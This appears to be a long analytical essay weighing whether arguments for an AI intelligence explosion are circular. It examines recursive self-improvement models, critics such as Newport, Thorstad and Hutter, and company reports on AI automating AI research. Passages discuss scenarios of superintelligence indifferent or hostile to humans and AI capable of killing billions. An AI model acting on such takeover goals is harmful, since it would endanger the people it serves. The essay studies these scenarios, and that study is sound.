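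Whether Yampolskiy's argument is circular depends on what he is trying to prove. Walsh doesn't deny that machines will surpass humans and doubts only that runaway growth would follow, so Yampolskiy can fairly assume a superhuman machine and argue about what would happen next. But his definition of superintelligence includes the ability Walsh questions. Walsh could accept that a machine might outdo everyone at medicine, law and chess, and still doubt that it would be good at AI research. Yampolskiy's definition implies only that a machine without that ability wouldn't yet count as superintelligent. The argument would be plainly circular if he had meant it to explain how the first superintelligence would come to exist.

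The conclusion about limits doesn't follow in any case, because a machine could be better than people at AI research and still be far from the best that physics allows. Yampolskiy seems to recognize that the reply is incomplete. He admits that the possibility of improving intelligence remains speculative, and says Walsh's objection is probably the strongest of the six.

Earlier in the paper, Yampolskiy summarizes an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that doesn't have this fault. It starts with an AI that can produce a slightly more capable one. Yampolskiy also points out that nobody knows how intelligent a system has to be before it can start improving itself, a problem that the circularity objection makes more serious. He suggests human level, but notes that human programmers have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, and still don't understand how it produces their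 intelligence.

If the threshold is at human level or lower, people only have to build something about as capable as themselves. If it is far above human level, they have to build a machine much more capable than themselves without help from the process that was supposed to produce one. The defender would then have no starting point and might be tempted to return to the ant comparison. The comparison with DNA is probably too pessimistic, since an AI researcher, human or not, can work on training programs that people wrote and can read. But the network that training produces is about as hard to read as DNA.

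El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?*, define ultraintelligence as intelligence that surpasses all human intelligence and "crucially, possesses the capacity to improve its own architecture". An ultraintelligent machine could therefore improve itself only by definition, and a definition can't show that anything fits it. They don't claim that it does. They say that the intelligence explosion is still a theory without empirical support, so they have not argued in a circle.

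They make a different mistake a little earlier. They describe a stage at which each program improves the next until the results are beyond human reach, and say this stage seems to have arrived because engineers don't know exactly how ChatGPT and DeepSeek produce their answers. But those engineers built the networks, and failing to understand a machine is no evidence that it designed itself.

### A separate case for the loop

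A defender of the intelligence explosion can avoid this objection by arguing for the starting point and the step before making claims about what a superintelligence could do. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* follows roughly this order. It is a reply by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think AI will change the world slowly. The group expects AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years. For most of its reasons, it refers readers to two other forecasts, one about when the loop will begin and one about how far it will raise AI's abilities.

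The post outlines the case. AI companies know how to use AI, face little regulation, and already use their latest models in their own work. No particular obstacle stops them from using each new model to help develop the next. The AI Futures Project agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the role of AI in research will increase gradually, without a single moment when self-improvement begins. But it compares this increase to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep, and thinks it could still be extremely fast.

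The argument is sound in form. It starts with a tool that human researchers already have and reaches superintelligence last, through generations of tools that each speed up work on the next. It could still fail if the tools don't help enough, or if each improvement is harder to find than the one before.

The AI Futures Project comes closer to circular reasoning when it says that the loop will end with models capable enough to make its opponents' claims about what AI can't do irrelevant. This is a fair answer to someone who lists things that a superintelligence could never do. But some of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would apply before a superintelligence existed, and it could not remove an obstacle that was preventing people from building it. They say, for example, that self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because safety limited how quickly each round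 of learning could expand. They also think that AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas and neglect others, which could slow down the research itself.

The AI Futures Project has a separate answer to the point about cars. Human teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so learning to drive doesn't inherently take twenty years. AI systems are slower because they need more data, but the project expects them to need less as they gain computing power, better algorithms and more ability to contribute to their own development. Only the last of these assumes that the loop is already working. The example of teenagers is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the loop.

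The post has its own version of the ant comparison. Suppose there had only ever been tree shrews (small mammals that look a little like squirrels), and Mozart was due to arrive in a few years. It would be sensible to discuss his arrival and to say that he would be more intelligent than the shrews. The comparison is a reply to people who call superintelligence meaningless. Mozart's arrival is an assumption in it, and the AI Futures Project doesn't treat the comparison as a reason to expect him.

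The post also argues against the idea that human ability is the highest possible, comparing it to seeing the fastest human run 25 miles per hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. This is a good reason not to rule out superintelligence, but it doesn't show that anyone will build it.

### Newport and deBoer

Newport asks readers to imagine a bioethics conference where someone tries to talk for an hour about the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The other scientists would interrupt to ask why the speaker was so sure anyone could soon clone one. If the answer was only that genetics seemed to be moving fast, they would laugh the speaker out of the room. Newport thinks people who discuss how to contain a superintelligence should get the same question. His complaint here is that they haven't explained how one would come about.

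Newport also describes a slide from "if" to "when". He says Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others spent years on the dangers of a rogue AI as a hypothetical question. They could justify this by expected value, which multiplies how bad an outcome would be by how likely it is, so even a very improbable catastrophe can deserve attention. After ChatGPT appeared, many of them began to ask what would happen when superintelligence arrived. Newport suggests they were eager to believe that events had proved them right.

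This is his guess about other people's motives, as he partly acknowledges. Even if he is right, people with a bad motive for a belief can also have good evidence for it. Moving from "if" towards "when" is reasonable as the evidence improves, so the important question is how much ChatGPT and its successors should have changed anyone's mind.

Newport comes closest to calling the argument circular when he describes what people say if he presses them long enough. They say that humans only have to make an AI slightly smarter than themselves, which will make a smarter one, and so on until there is a Skynet, the hostile computer system in the Terminator films. He calls this "a rhetorical sleight-of-hand". But the reasoning is not circular, because it starts with a slightly smarter AI and then repeats the step of each AI making a smarter one. His real objection is that nobody can explain how to make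 the first of these AIs. As evidence, he said that the best coding models of 2025 struggled to produce much beyond basic demonstrations. Better coding models would weaken that evidence, which would not be enough to rescue the argument if it were circular.

Newport returned to the subject in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, published in September 2026, the day after several Anthropic employees said online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. He says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or even whether it is possible. In his view, AI companies avoid this problem by claiming that their models will solve it. He calls this claim "a rhetorical crutch" and a "warmed-over" version of an idea that futurists have promoted since the 1960s.

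The age of the idea doesn't count against it, since people wrote about flying to the moon long before anyone could do it. Whether the companies are arguing in a circle depends on which models they mean. If they mean that present models, or slightly better ones, can do the work of human AI researchers, anyone with access to the models can test that claim. If they mean that a model far beyond us will discover what no human could, they are giving the defender's answer from the exchange.

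One of Newport's readers went further and argued that superintelligence is impossible. One definition this reader considers requires a superintelligent machine to make no mistakes and to be able to decide the truth of every logical statement. Mathematicians have proved that no machine can do this. But Bostrom's definition doesn't require it, and people can't decide every logical statement either. Neither critics nor defenders can settle whether superintelligence is possible by choosing a definition.

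In *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, the essayist Freddie deBoer calls runaway AI an "entirely unproven leap". He says the story needs a sudden development in AI that makes self-improvement possible, leads to superintelligence, gives the system intentions, and makes it want to destroy humanity. He is amazed that people treat all this as inevitable.

Arithmetic supports him. Even if each of the four had an 80 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be only about 41 percent. But the ant argument doesn't require the machine to want to destroy anyone, because Hawking's dam-builder has nothing against the ants. Without that requirement, the figure rises to about 51 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, but a person could think every part of the story likely and still be far from certain of the whole.

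DeBoer also says that nobody has defined runaway AI well enough for any prediction about it to be wrong, which is too sweeping. The AI Futures Project expects the loop to start within ten years, and if nothing like it has happened by then, the forecast will have been wrong. He is right that people will argue about the result unless somebody says beforehand what would count as a loop. He complains that the case lacks evidence and that people have mistaken speculation for fact, not that the argument is circular.

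### An argument from brains

A commenter on Newport's 2025 article gave a reason to take superintelligence seriously that doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. The commenter, whom another reader calls Steven, works on the safety of superintelligence but doubts that large language models will lead to it.

He starts from human brains, which can do things far beyond today's language models using algorithms that nobody has worked out yet. If people discovered those algorithms, they could run them on computer chips, much faster and on a much larger scale. He thinks the result would be a superintelligence even if it never improved its own design.

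This argument is not circular, since everyone already accepts that brains exist. It also responds well to Newport's doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all. But it assumes that a chip can do what a brain does, which a few critics deny, and that speed and scale would be enough to produce superintelligence.

Another commenter replied that something can be physically possible and still be out of reach. The brain is a physical object, so it should be possible in principle to read minds or copy one into a computer, but nobody seems close to doing either. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the existence of brains shows that superintelligence is near, but Steven doesn't claim that. He says it could easily take more than twenty years, but that anyone who is 95 percent sure it will take longer is overconfident. He thinks 50 percent is a much more reasonable guess, and that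 reasonable people might say anything from 20 to 80 percent.

His argument supports the comparison with ants less well. A faster brain on a larger scale would be like Harris's tireless researchers, whose work people could still follow. So the existence of brains is a reason to believe something could meet Bostrom's definition, but not that it would have thoughts we could never understand.

Steven also uses Newport's Tyrannosaurus example against him. He imagines that tens of thousands of experts are spending billions of dollars to clone one, that nearly all of them expect to succeed eventually, and that some of the field's founders warn that it might cause human extinction. In that case, he argues, people should certainly be giving talks about fences. He is right that Newport's speaker seems ridiculous partly because no such effort exists. The comparison is also unfair because the DNA needed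 to clone a Tyrannosaurus decayed long ago, while researchers have billions of working brains to study. Newport could still reply that money and confidence have not always produced the promised invention. The commenter who mentioned mind reading gives the example of fusion power, which people keep predicting will arrive in fifteen years.

Steven doesn't think people need proof before they prepare. Nobody can prove that a space heater next to the curtains will start a fire, but it is still sensible to move the heater. The example also shows that people can say "might" and try to estimate how likely the outcome is, instead of choosing between "if" and "when".

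### What the objection defeats

The circularity objection defeats the ant comparison as an explanation of how AI would begin to improve itself, and the size of the gap as evidence that an explosion will happen. If the gap comes from repeated self-improvement, as Urban thinks, then explaining the self-improvement by the gap is circular. Urban avoids this because his machine starts improving itself while it is still less intelligent than humans.

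The same objection applies when people appeal to a future superintelligence to dismiss practical difficulties. If someone says that AI companies will run short of electricity, a defender might answer that a superintelligence would find a way to produce more. That is reasonable if the shortage comes after the superintelligence is built, but not if it would prevent anyone from building one. The AI Futures Project gets the order right when it says that companies could use a superintelligence to cut through red tape once they have one.

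Yudkowsky's skyscraper and Hawking's dam survive the objection on the conditional reading, because both men use them to describe how a superintelligence might treat people, not where it would come from. Another commenter on Newport's 2025 article, a computer engineer who is very sceptical of the excitement about AI, took the conditional reading to be the main point of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The engineer cares about what position people would be in if they found out they could build a superintelligence, regardless of how they would do it or whether they can, and thinks it would be better to have treaties in place by then. It is sensible to ask this before anyone knows how to build a superintelligence, but how much governments should give up for such a treaty depends partly on how likely superintelligence is.

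## How an intelligence explosion could begin without a superintelligence

The likelihood of superintelligence depends partly on a first system able to improve AI and a reason why each improvement leads to the next. The ant comparison leaves out both. The philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply them in *The Singularity* (2010). His argument starts from a machine about as intelligent as a person and reaches superintelligence only at the end, so the circularity objection doesn't apply.

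### Chalmers's three premises

The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI, a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, a machine far more intelligent than any human.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++, as long as nothing gets in the way. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, lists the obstacles Chalmers considers, including disasters, active prevention and a lack of interest in building such machines. Chalmers uses "far more intelligent" to mean at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. This is close to the gap claim, but Chalmers reaches it as a conclusion instead of assuming it as a premise.

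The first premise rests partly on the idea that the brain is a machine, so people could eventually build something that does what it does. The second depends on whether their method can be extended to build something smarter. Parents already produce human-level minds, but they can't produce a smarter baby by putting in more effort. Engineers who had trained a human-level AI could train a larger one, or train one for longer. People could therefore build AI+ themselves, and only the third premise requires machines that improve machines.

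To support the third premise, Chalmers proposes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks denying this is the most promising way to resist his argument. If each machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, then after 73 generations the latest machine is more than a thousand times as intelligent as the first, assuming intelligence can be measured this way. But if each percentage gain is nine-tenths of the one before (10 percent, then 9, then 8.1), no machine ever reaches 2.7 times the starting level.

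Chalmers's evidence for proportionate gains is thin. He points out that Alan Turing helped design the computer while an average person designed nothing of importance, so a fairly small difference between people made a large difference to what they built. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It can't show that the pattern would continue through dozens of generations of machines.

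### Many copies of one researcher

An intelligence explosion could begin with less than Chalmers's first premise requires. The first system only has to do AI research about as well as the people who built it, and it might be bad at poetry or at running a business. Because a company can run many copies of a program, such a system could be more useful than one extra employee.

Suppose a company employs 1,000 AI researchers and has a million spare chips, and its new system needs ten chips to do one researcher's work. The company can run 100,000 copies, which gives it 101 times as much research labour. Progress would speed up by less, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. Economists often allow for this by raising the amount of labour to a power, λ, no greater than 1. If λ is 0.7, the company's research goes about 25 times as fast.

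The number of copies would also grow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes models in which the amount of AI labour equals computing power multiplied by how efficiently AI uses it. If the copies find a way to halve the computing power each of them needs, the company can run twice as many on the same chips, and they can then look for further reductions.

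### A model of the loop

Let *A* stand for the level of AI, measured here by how much research it can do with a fixed amount of computing. A simple model of its growth is:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^(1+*d*)

The left side is the speed at which *A* rises, and *k* sets the overall pace. In the exponent, *d* measures the returns to research after allowing for improvements becoming harder to find. When *A* doubles, it rises 2^(1+*d*) times as fast but must rise twice as far to double again. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2^(1+*d*), or 2^(−*d*), times as long as the one before.

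If the first doubling takes a year, the times for three values of *d* are:

| *d* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten together | First twenty together | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 years | 0.29 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years | 7.7 years |
| 0 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years | No limit |
| −0.2 | 1.15 years | 3.5 years | 20 years | 101 years | No limit |

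Ten doublings multiply *A* by about a thousand, and twenty multiply it by about a million. When *d* is 0.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that all of them together take only 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, times as long as the first. When *d* is −0.2, growth slows, though *A* still rises a thousandfold in twenty years. These values of *d* are hypothetical, but they show how much growth depends on whether *d* is slightly above or below zero.

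In the models in Forethought's paper, *d* is λ − β, where β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5. Doubling *A* doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^0.7, or 1.62. Improvements also become harder to find, which multiplies the rate by 2^(−0.5), or 0.71. The net effect is to multiply the rate by 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If β were 0.9, the added difficulty would outweigh the extra researchers and growth would slow.

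With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows whenever the research gets harder. Progress in AI has depended on companies hiring more people and buying more chips. If an AI system could do the research, each improvement would also enlarge the workforce looking for the next one.

### The length of each cycle

The result for *d* = 0.2 can't hold indefinitely, because it would fit infinitely many doublings into less than eight years. People who use models like this generally expect them to fail before that point. As a caution, Thorstad cites a well-known 1960 model of world population. Population growth had been accelerating, and the model projected that the population would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

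The model of the loop also treats improvement as continuous, but it would happen in steps, because an AI can't help design its successor's successor until somebody has built the successor. Forethought's paper compares this with audio feedback, where a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the noise grows in steps of that length. For AI, each step might take months or years.

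The paper proves that growth in such steps reaches infinity in a finite time only if the gains add up without limit and the lengths of the cycles add up to a finite time. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to two years, but the total for cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on grows without limit. If no cycle can be shorter than a day, or even a second, only a finite number of them fit into any period, and *A* stays finite however large each gain is.

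This is a weaker limit than it might seem. Suppose a system improves by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third, and so on. The cycles never get shorter and *A* never becomes infinite, but after a year the system is about 310 times as capable as when it started. A constant speed-up could be disruptive too. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress.

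The minimum length of a cycle depends on what the AI is improving. Designing the next generation of chipmaking machines could take decades, and improving the main training process takes months. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools can take seconds. But the fastest cycles can probably improve the AI the least overall, because a model that only rewrites the software around it will soon run out of useful changes.

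Forethought's paper suggests a plausible course of events in which growth begins at the pace of human research and speeds up as AI takes over more of the work and shortens the research cycles. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, growth continues at a steady but much higher percentage rate, and eventually levels off. This assumes that each cycle improves the system by about the same proportion, the assumption that critics of the intelligence explosion most often dispute.

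### When improvements become harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and the rest are deeper and more wary. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

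He expects machines doing AI research to have the same trouble, because the difficulty comes from the problem and not from whoever works on it. This is a good reason to think β is above zero, but it doesn't show that β is greater than λ, as it would have to be for the loop to slow down.

One of Thorstad's own examples suggests that falling research productivity might not keep the loop from speeding up. Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 even though semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive, because companies spent far more on it. Capacity doubled 21 or 22 times in that period, so each doubling needed about 14 percent more research effort than the last to stay on schedule. In the model of the loop, each doubling of *A* supplies 100 percent more AI researchers. If AI improvements became harder to find only as quickly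 as chip improvements did, the loop would speed up.

But AI research may be more like drug discovery than chipmaking. Even the record for chips may be too encouraging, because the extra spending bought factories and equipment as well as labour. Thorstad adds that the best transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, so chipmakers can't keep shrinking them as they have.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, considers a less favourable case. He uses Bostrom's formula, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If effort rises with intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows by a constant amount per year. This is like setting *d* to −1, so each doubling takes twice as long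 as the last. Benthall shows that this could happen, but he has no measurement of recalcitrance and presents the point as less than decisive.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing have produced at best steady, linear gains. For chess and Go, whether the gains are linear depends on the scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains 40 points every year improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in odds. Forethought's paper uses this example to argue that it is unclear which description is better. The loop depends on how much sooner the next improvement arrives, which neither Elo nor odds measures.

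### Waiting for experiments

More researchers also help less if they spend much of their time waiting. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest can't, the whole process can never go more than ten times as fast. If AI does nine-tenths of the work in AI research a hundred times faster than people do, research as a whole speeds up about 9.2 times. If AI does that part a thousand times faster, research still speeds up only 9.9 times.

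Much of the waiting in AI research is for computers. The model of the loop treats chips as hardware for running AI researchers, but those researchers also need chips to train experimental systems and test their ideas. If thinking can replace most experiments, a growing workforce will keep speeding up research. But if each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing for experiments, adding researchers without adding chips won't speed it up.

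The loop itself might relieve part of this shortage. More efficient training methods would reduce the computing each experiment needs, and better researchers would waste fewer experiments. They could also try ideas on small systems first, though an idea that works in a small system can fail in a large one. How far labour can replace computing is therefore one of the most important unknowns in the argument, and we can't settle it by logic alone.

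In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated how much intelligence helps when every idea needs a test. The simulated researcher picks the most promising idea with probability *p*, and otherwise picks at random. If a share *r* of the ideas would work, each pick succeeds with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. A superintelligent researcher with *p* = 0.9 is therefore at most nine times as fast as an ordinary one with *p* = 0.1, and comes close to that only when very few ideas would work. In the simulations, it was 1.8 to 8.9 times as fast.

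How long each test took mattered more. When tests took a hundred times as long, even a researcher who always picked the best idea needed 902 units of time to finish instead of 9.4, though the two simulations also differed in other ways.

Luuk's limit of nine follows from how he defines intelligence. His best researcher chooses perfectly from a list of ideas, but it can't add a better one or invent a quicker test. Luuk also accepts that the delay matters much less for purely digital work. Much of AI research is digital, so his argument applies more strongly to what an AI might do with new materials or medicines than to the start of the loop.

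In a related argument, Benthall says a system can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or collecting better data. Accuracy and speed have limits, and a system can't choose better starting assumptions without learning from something. That leaves data, which the system can't get just by thinking. AlphaZero, an apparent counterexample, produced its own data by playing against itself, but it could use the rules of chess to determine who had won each game. A system has no such rules for determining whether a plan for reducing poverty was a good one.

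### A genius in a locked room

The writer Ted Chiang doubts that greater intelligence would bring the ability to create still greater intelligence. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a personal blog post, quotes and answers his essay. Chiang sees no reason to suppose that a person with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise someone else's IQ from 300 to 350. He also considers a program as able as an average human programmer, running a hundred times faster for a year, and compares this to locking an average person in a room for a hundred years with a programming task.

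The blog post replies that 50 points is an arbitrary step. It seems easier to believe that someone with an IQ of 300 could produce someone with an IQ of 301, and fifty such steps would reach 350. Using smaller steps makes the first one more plausible, but it doesn't show that the fiftieth would be as easy as the first.

The post's better reply is that engineers don't need to understand a trained network to make a more capable one, because giving it more computing power often works. People can't add a second brain to their own, so this weakens the comparison with IQ. But as Yampolskiy pointed out, buying more computing power doesn't make a system better at improving itself.

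Chiang's locked room contains only one person. A company running 100,000 copies of an AI system would have something closer to a large research institute, whose members could divide up problems, run experiments and check each other's work. An institute of average programmers might still achieve little, so the starting system has to be about as good as the researchers who are improving AI now.

Chiang also discusses compilers, which show how self-improvement can stop early. A compiler that makes other programs run faster can compile itself, and it will then run faster too. Compiling itself again gains nothing, because its method hasn't changed. An AI that only made its own code more efficient might stop improving for the same reason. To keep improving, it would have to find new methods, as human researchers do.

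### Being good at building AI

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in more than one sense. He takes it to mean the ability to do nearly everything human minds can do, including designing AI, when he argues that a superintelligence would be better than people at designing AI. But he treats it as a single quantity when he argues that the superintelligence's own intelligence would then grow exponentially. A machine could have a lot of that quantity and still be useless at building AI, as Walsh also objected. And if intelligence is a collection of separate skills, a single improvement need not raise them all.

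Thorstad makes a similar objection to Chalmers's example of Turing. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they couldn't have designed a computer. His success is evidence about skill at design, which is different from intelligence.

A commenter on the forum post replies that an AI could improve several skills at once. A simpler answer is to let *A* measure only skill at AI research. The loop then needs only a system that is good at AI research and whose work leads to systems that are better at it, even if none of them has general intelligence.

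This answer explains how the explosion could begin, but makes it less certain that it would end in a superintelligence. The loop would produce a superb AI researcher, but a superintelligence has to be superb at almost everything. The AI researcher could presumably build systems for medicine, law or diplomacy, but it would need data from those fields and ways to tell good work from bad. So it might reach superhuman skill at programming long before it could negotiate a treaty.

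### A theorem about designers

Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, offers a mathematical reason for doubt. He considers idealized machines that have unlimited time to list the mathematical facts they know, and he measures their intelligence with ordinals, which are numbers that extend counting past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on.

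Some computer programs can stand for ordinals. Each stands for the smallest ordinal greater than those of the programs it prints. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, a program that prints only that program stands for 1, and a program that prints only the program for 1 stands for 2. A program that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever stands for ω. On Alexander's measure, a machine's intelligence is the smallest ordinal greater than all those for which it knows a program.

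Suppose a machine S designs a machine T, knows T's code, and knows that T believes only true things about mathematics. S can write a program that runs T and prints every program that T recognizes as standing for an ordinal. Since S knows that T makes no mistakes, S knows that the program it wrote stands for an ordinal. This ordinal is greater than all the ones T knows, so S is more intelligent than T.

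It follows that no machine can design a more intelligent successor while knowing both its code and its truthfulness. A sequence of ordinals also can't decrease forever, so there can't be an endless chain of machines in which each knows the code and truthfulness of the next. Alexander takes this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, though he claims only that an explosion isn't inevitable. He allows one exception, in which two machines each write half of a successor and keep their halves secret from each other.

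A much easier way out of the argument is that designers hardly ever know that their creations believe only true things. Companies have the code of their language models and still can't guarantee that the models will get a sum right. Alexander's measure also ignores speed. DeepMind's engineers had AlphaZero's code and, given unlimited time, could have worked out every move it would make, but they would still have lost to it in a game lasting an afternoon. Without the measure, only the result about endless chains remains, and that doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, which might need no more than twenty generations.

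### Faster minds and smarter minds

If the loop starts, it might make minds faster and more numerous without making them much smarter. In the model, *A* measures how efficiently AI uses computing, so a thousandfold increase means a thousand times as much research from the same chips. Forethought's paper calls this a labour explosion and says such models leave out intelligence itself. It describes them as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

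Hutter explains the difference by imagining a society of simulated people. If a faster computer speeds up both the people and their surroundings, they won't notice any change. An outside observer will see centuries of their history pass quickly, but none of them will have become more intelligent. If only the people speed up, they will have longer to think about everything they observe and should make better decisions. Even then, there is probably a limit to how much anyone can learn from a given amount of information. Hutter adds that speed is not what makes humans more intelligent than dogs.

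A larger group isn't necessarily more intelligent. Hutter notes that an ant colony seems more intelligent than a single ant, but nobody knows how far this continues as a group grows, and larger committees don't reliably make better decisions. He thinks an intelligence explosion on a fixed amount of computing is implausible even with better algorithms. This conflicts with the growth model, which keeps computing fixed. The disagreement is partly about what "intelligence explosion" means, because the amount of research could explode, as the model predicts, even if no single researcher became much smarter.

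Intelligence may also have an upper limit. In noughts and crosses, a player who never makes a mistake can't improve. Chess has a perfect strategy too, though working it out would take far more computing power than anyone could build. Hutter describes a measure of intelligence that scores a machine between 0 and 1 by averaging its success over every environment it might face. A perfect score is theoretically possible, but no real computer could achieve it.

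With a limit like this, whether intelligence seems to explode can depend on how people measure it. Suppose a machine's score *I* rises from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999. If we report 1/(1 − *I*) instead, the score goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and becomes infinite when *I* reaches 1. Forethought's paper gives a more practical example. The average time a machine works before making a mistake becomes infinite if it stops making mistakes, but that only means it has become perfectly reliable at the tasks in question.

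Hutter doubts that humans are close to the limit, though he can't rule it out. He sees no good reason for evolution to have stopped near the top. But progress could end well below the limit for reasons unrelated to intelligence in general. Forethought's paper lists several, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. The starting system could also have a weakness that its successors inherit and never overcome.

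Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Reply* defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence. A process that stopped earlier wouldn't meet that definition, but it could still transform the world. A company with a million tireless AI researchers, each about as good as its best human one, might do decades of work in a year. Hutter adds that in a close contest, a tiny advantage in intelligence could decide who wins, as split seconds do in sport.

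None of this would make humans like ants in the sense Urban intended. Hutter says that if humans are not too far below the limit, they could record what the faster minds did, play it back in slow motion and understand it. He thinks we are probably further below it than that. If so, and if the loop made machines intelligent enough, the recording might be as useless to us as a slow-motion film of people building a dam would be to an ant.

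## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

If an intelligence explosion can begin with systems no cleverer than people, there should be signs of it before any superintelligence exists. AI systems would be doing AI research, and their results would improve later systems enough to speed up the next round of research. But AI could also do the research without speeding it up. For example, a company that replaced all its researchers with AI systems that were equally good and cost the same would have completely automated its research but would progress no faster.

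### What the companies report

Public tests show that AI systems are good at parts of AI development. On one test in 2024, they could reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data about 20 percent of the time, and fifteen months later they had nearly mastered the test. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Most of it is therefore self-reported. It is hard to guess which way a company might distort its figures, because saying that its AI is building better AI could both attract investors and alarm regulators.

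In September 2026, Anthropic published its own measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology. At AL0, AI plays no part in the work. At AL3, it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leading", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, no human is involved.

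Anthropic examined internal records, including Slack messages, to rate the role of its AI, Claude, in its research and development. It found that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude either collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the work, and none was at AL5. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the figure for March as 1 percent, so nearly all of the rise happened in about five months.

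A share like this can rise without AI replacing any human work. If a team does 100 tasks itself and has AI lead another 35 that the team would otherwise have skipped, AI leads 26 percent of the total. Outsiders may soon be able to check such figures. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several other organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to its employees'.

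OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published eleven days before Anthropic's figures, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's research staff use agents, which are AI systems that use tools to work through a task. By mid-August, the staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of their own. Before June, they had used less agent time than they worked themselves.

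An agent's workday is eight hours of running time, so hours spent on a bad idea still count toward the total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly says that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI also used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The success rates leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so they probably give more weight to work that is easy to check. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced, and people still chose the research priorities.

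One of OpenAI's less formal observations is more persuasive. Several teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers had presumably found that agents could fix the problems, since they had no reason to skip meetings they still found useful just to improve a statistic.

### Two papers that the experts rejected

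Independent evidence is scarcer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of a research paper that wasn't yet public, and asked the paper's authors to grade what the agents wrote. The agents couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the question.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a model's input no longer resembles its training data. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, extra computing power for experiments, and internet access.

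The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

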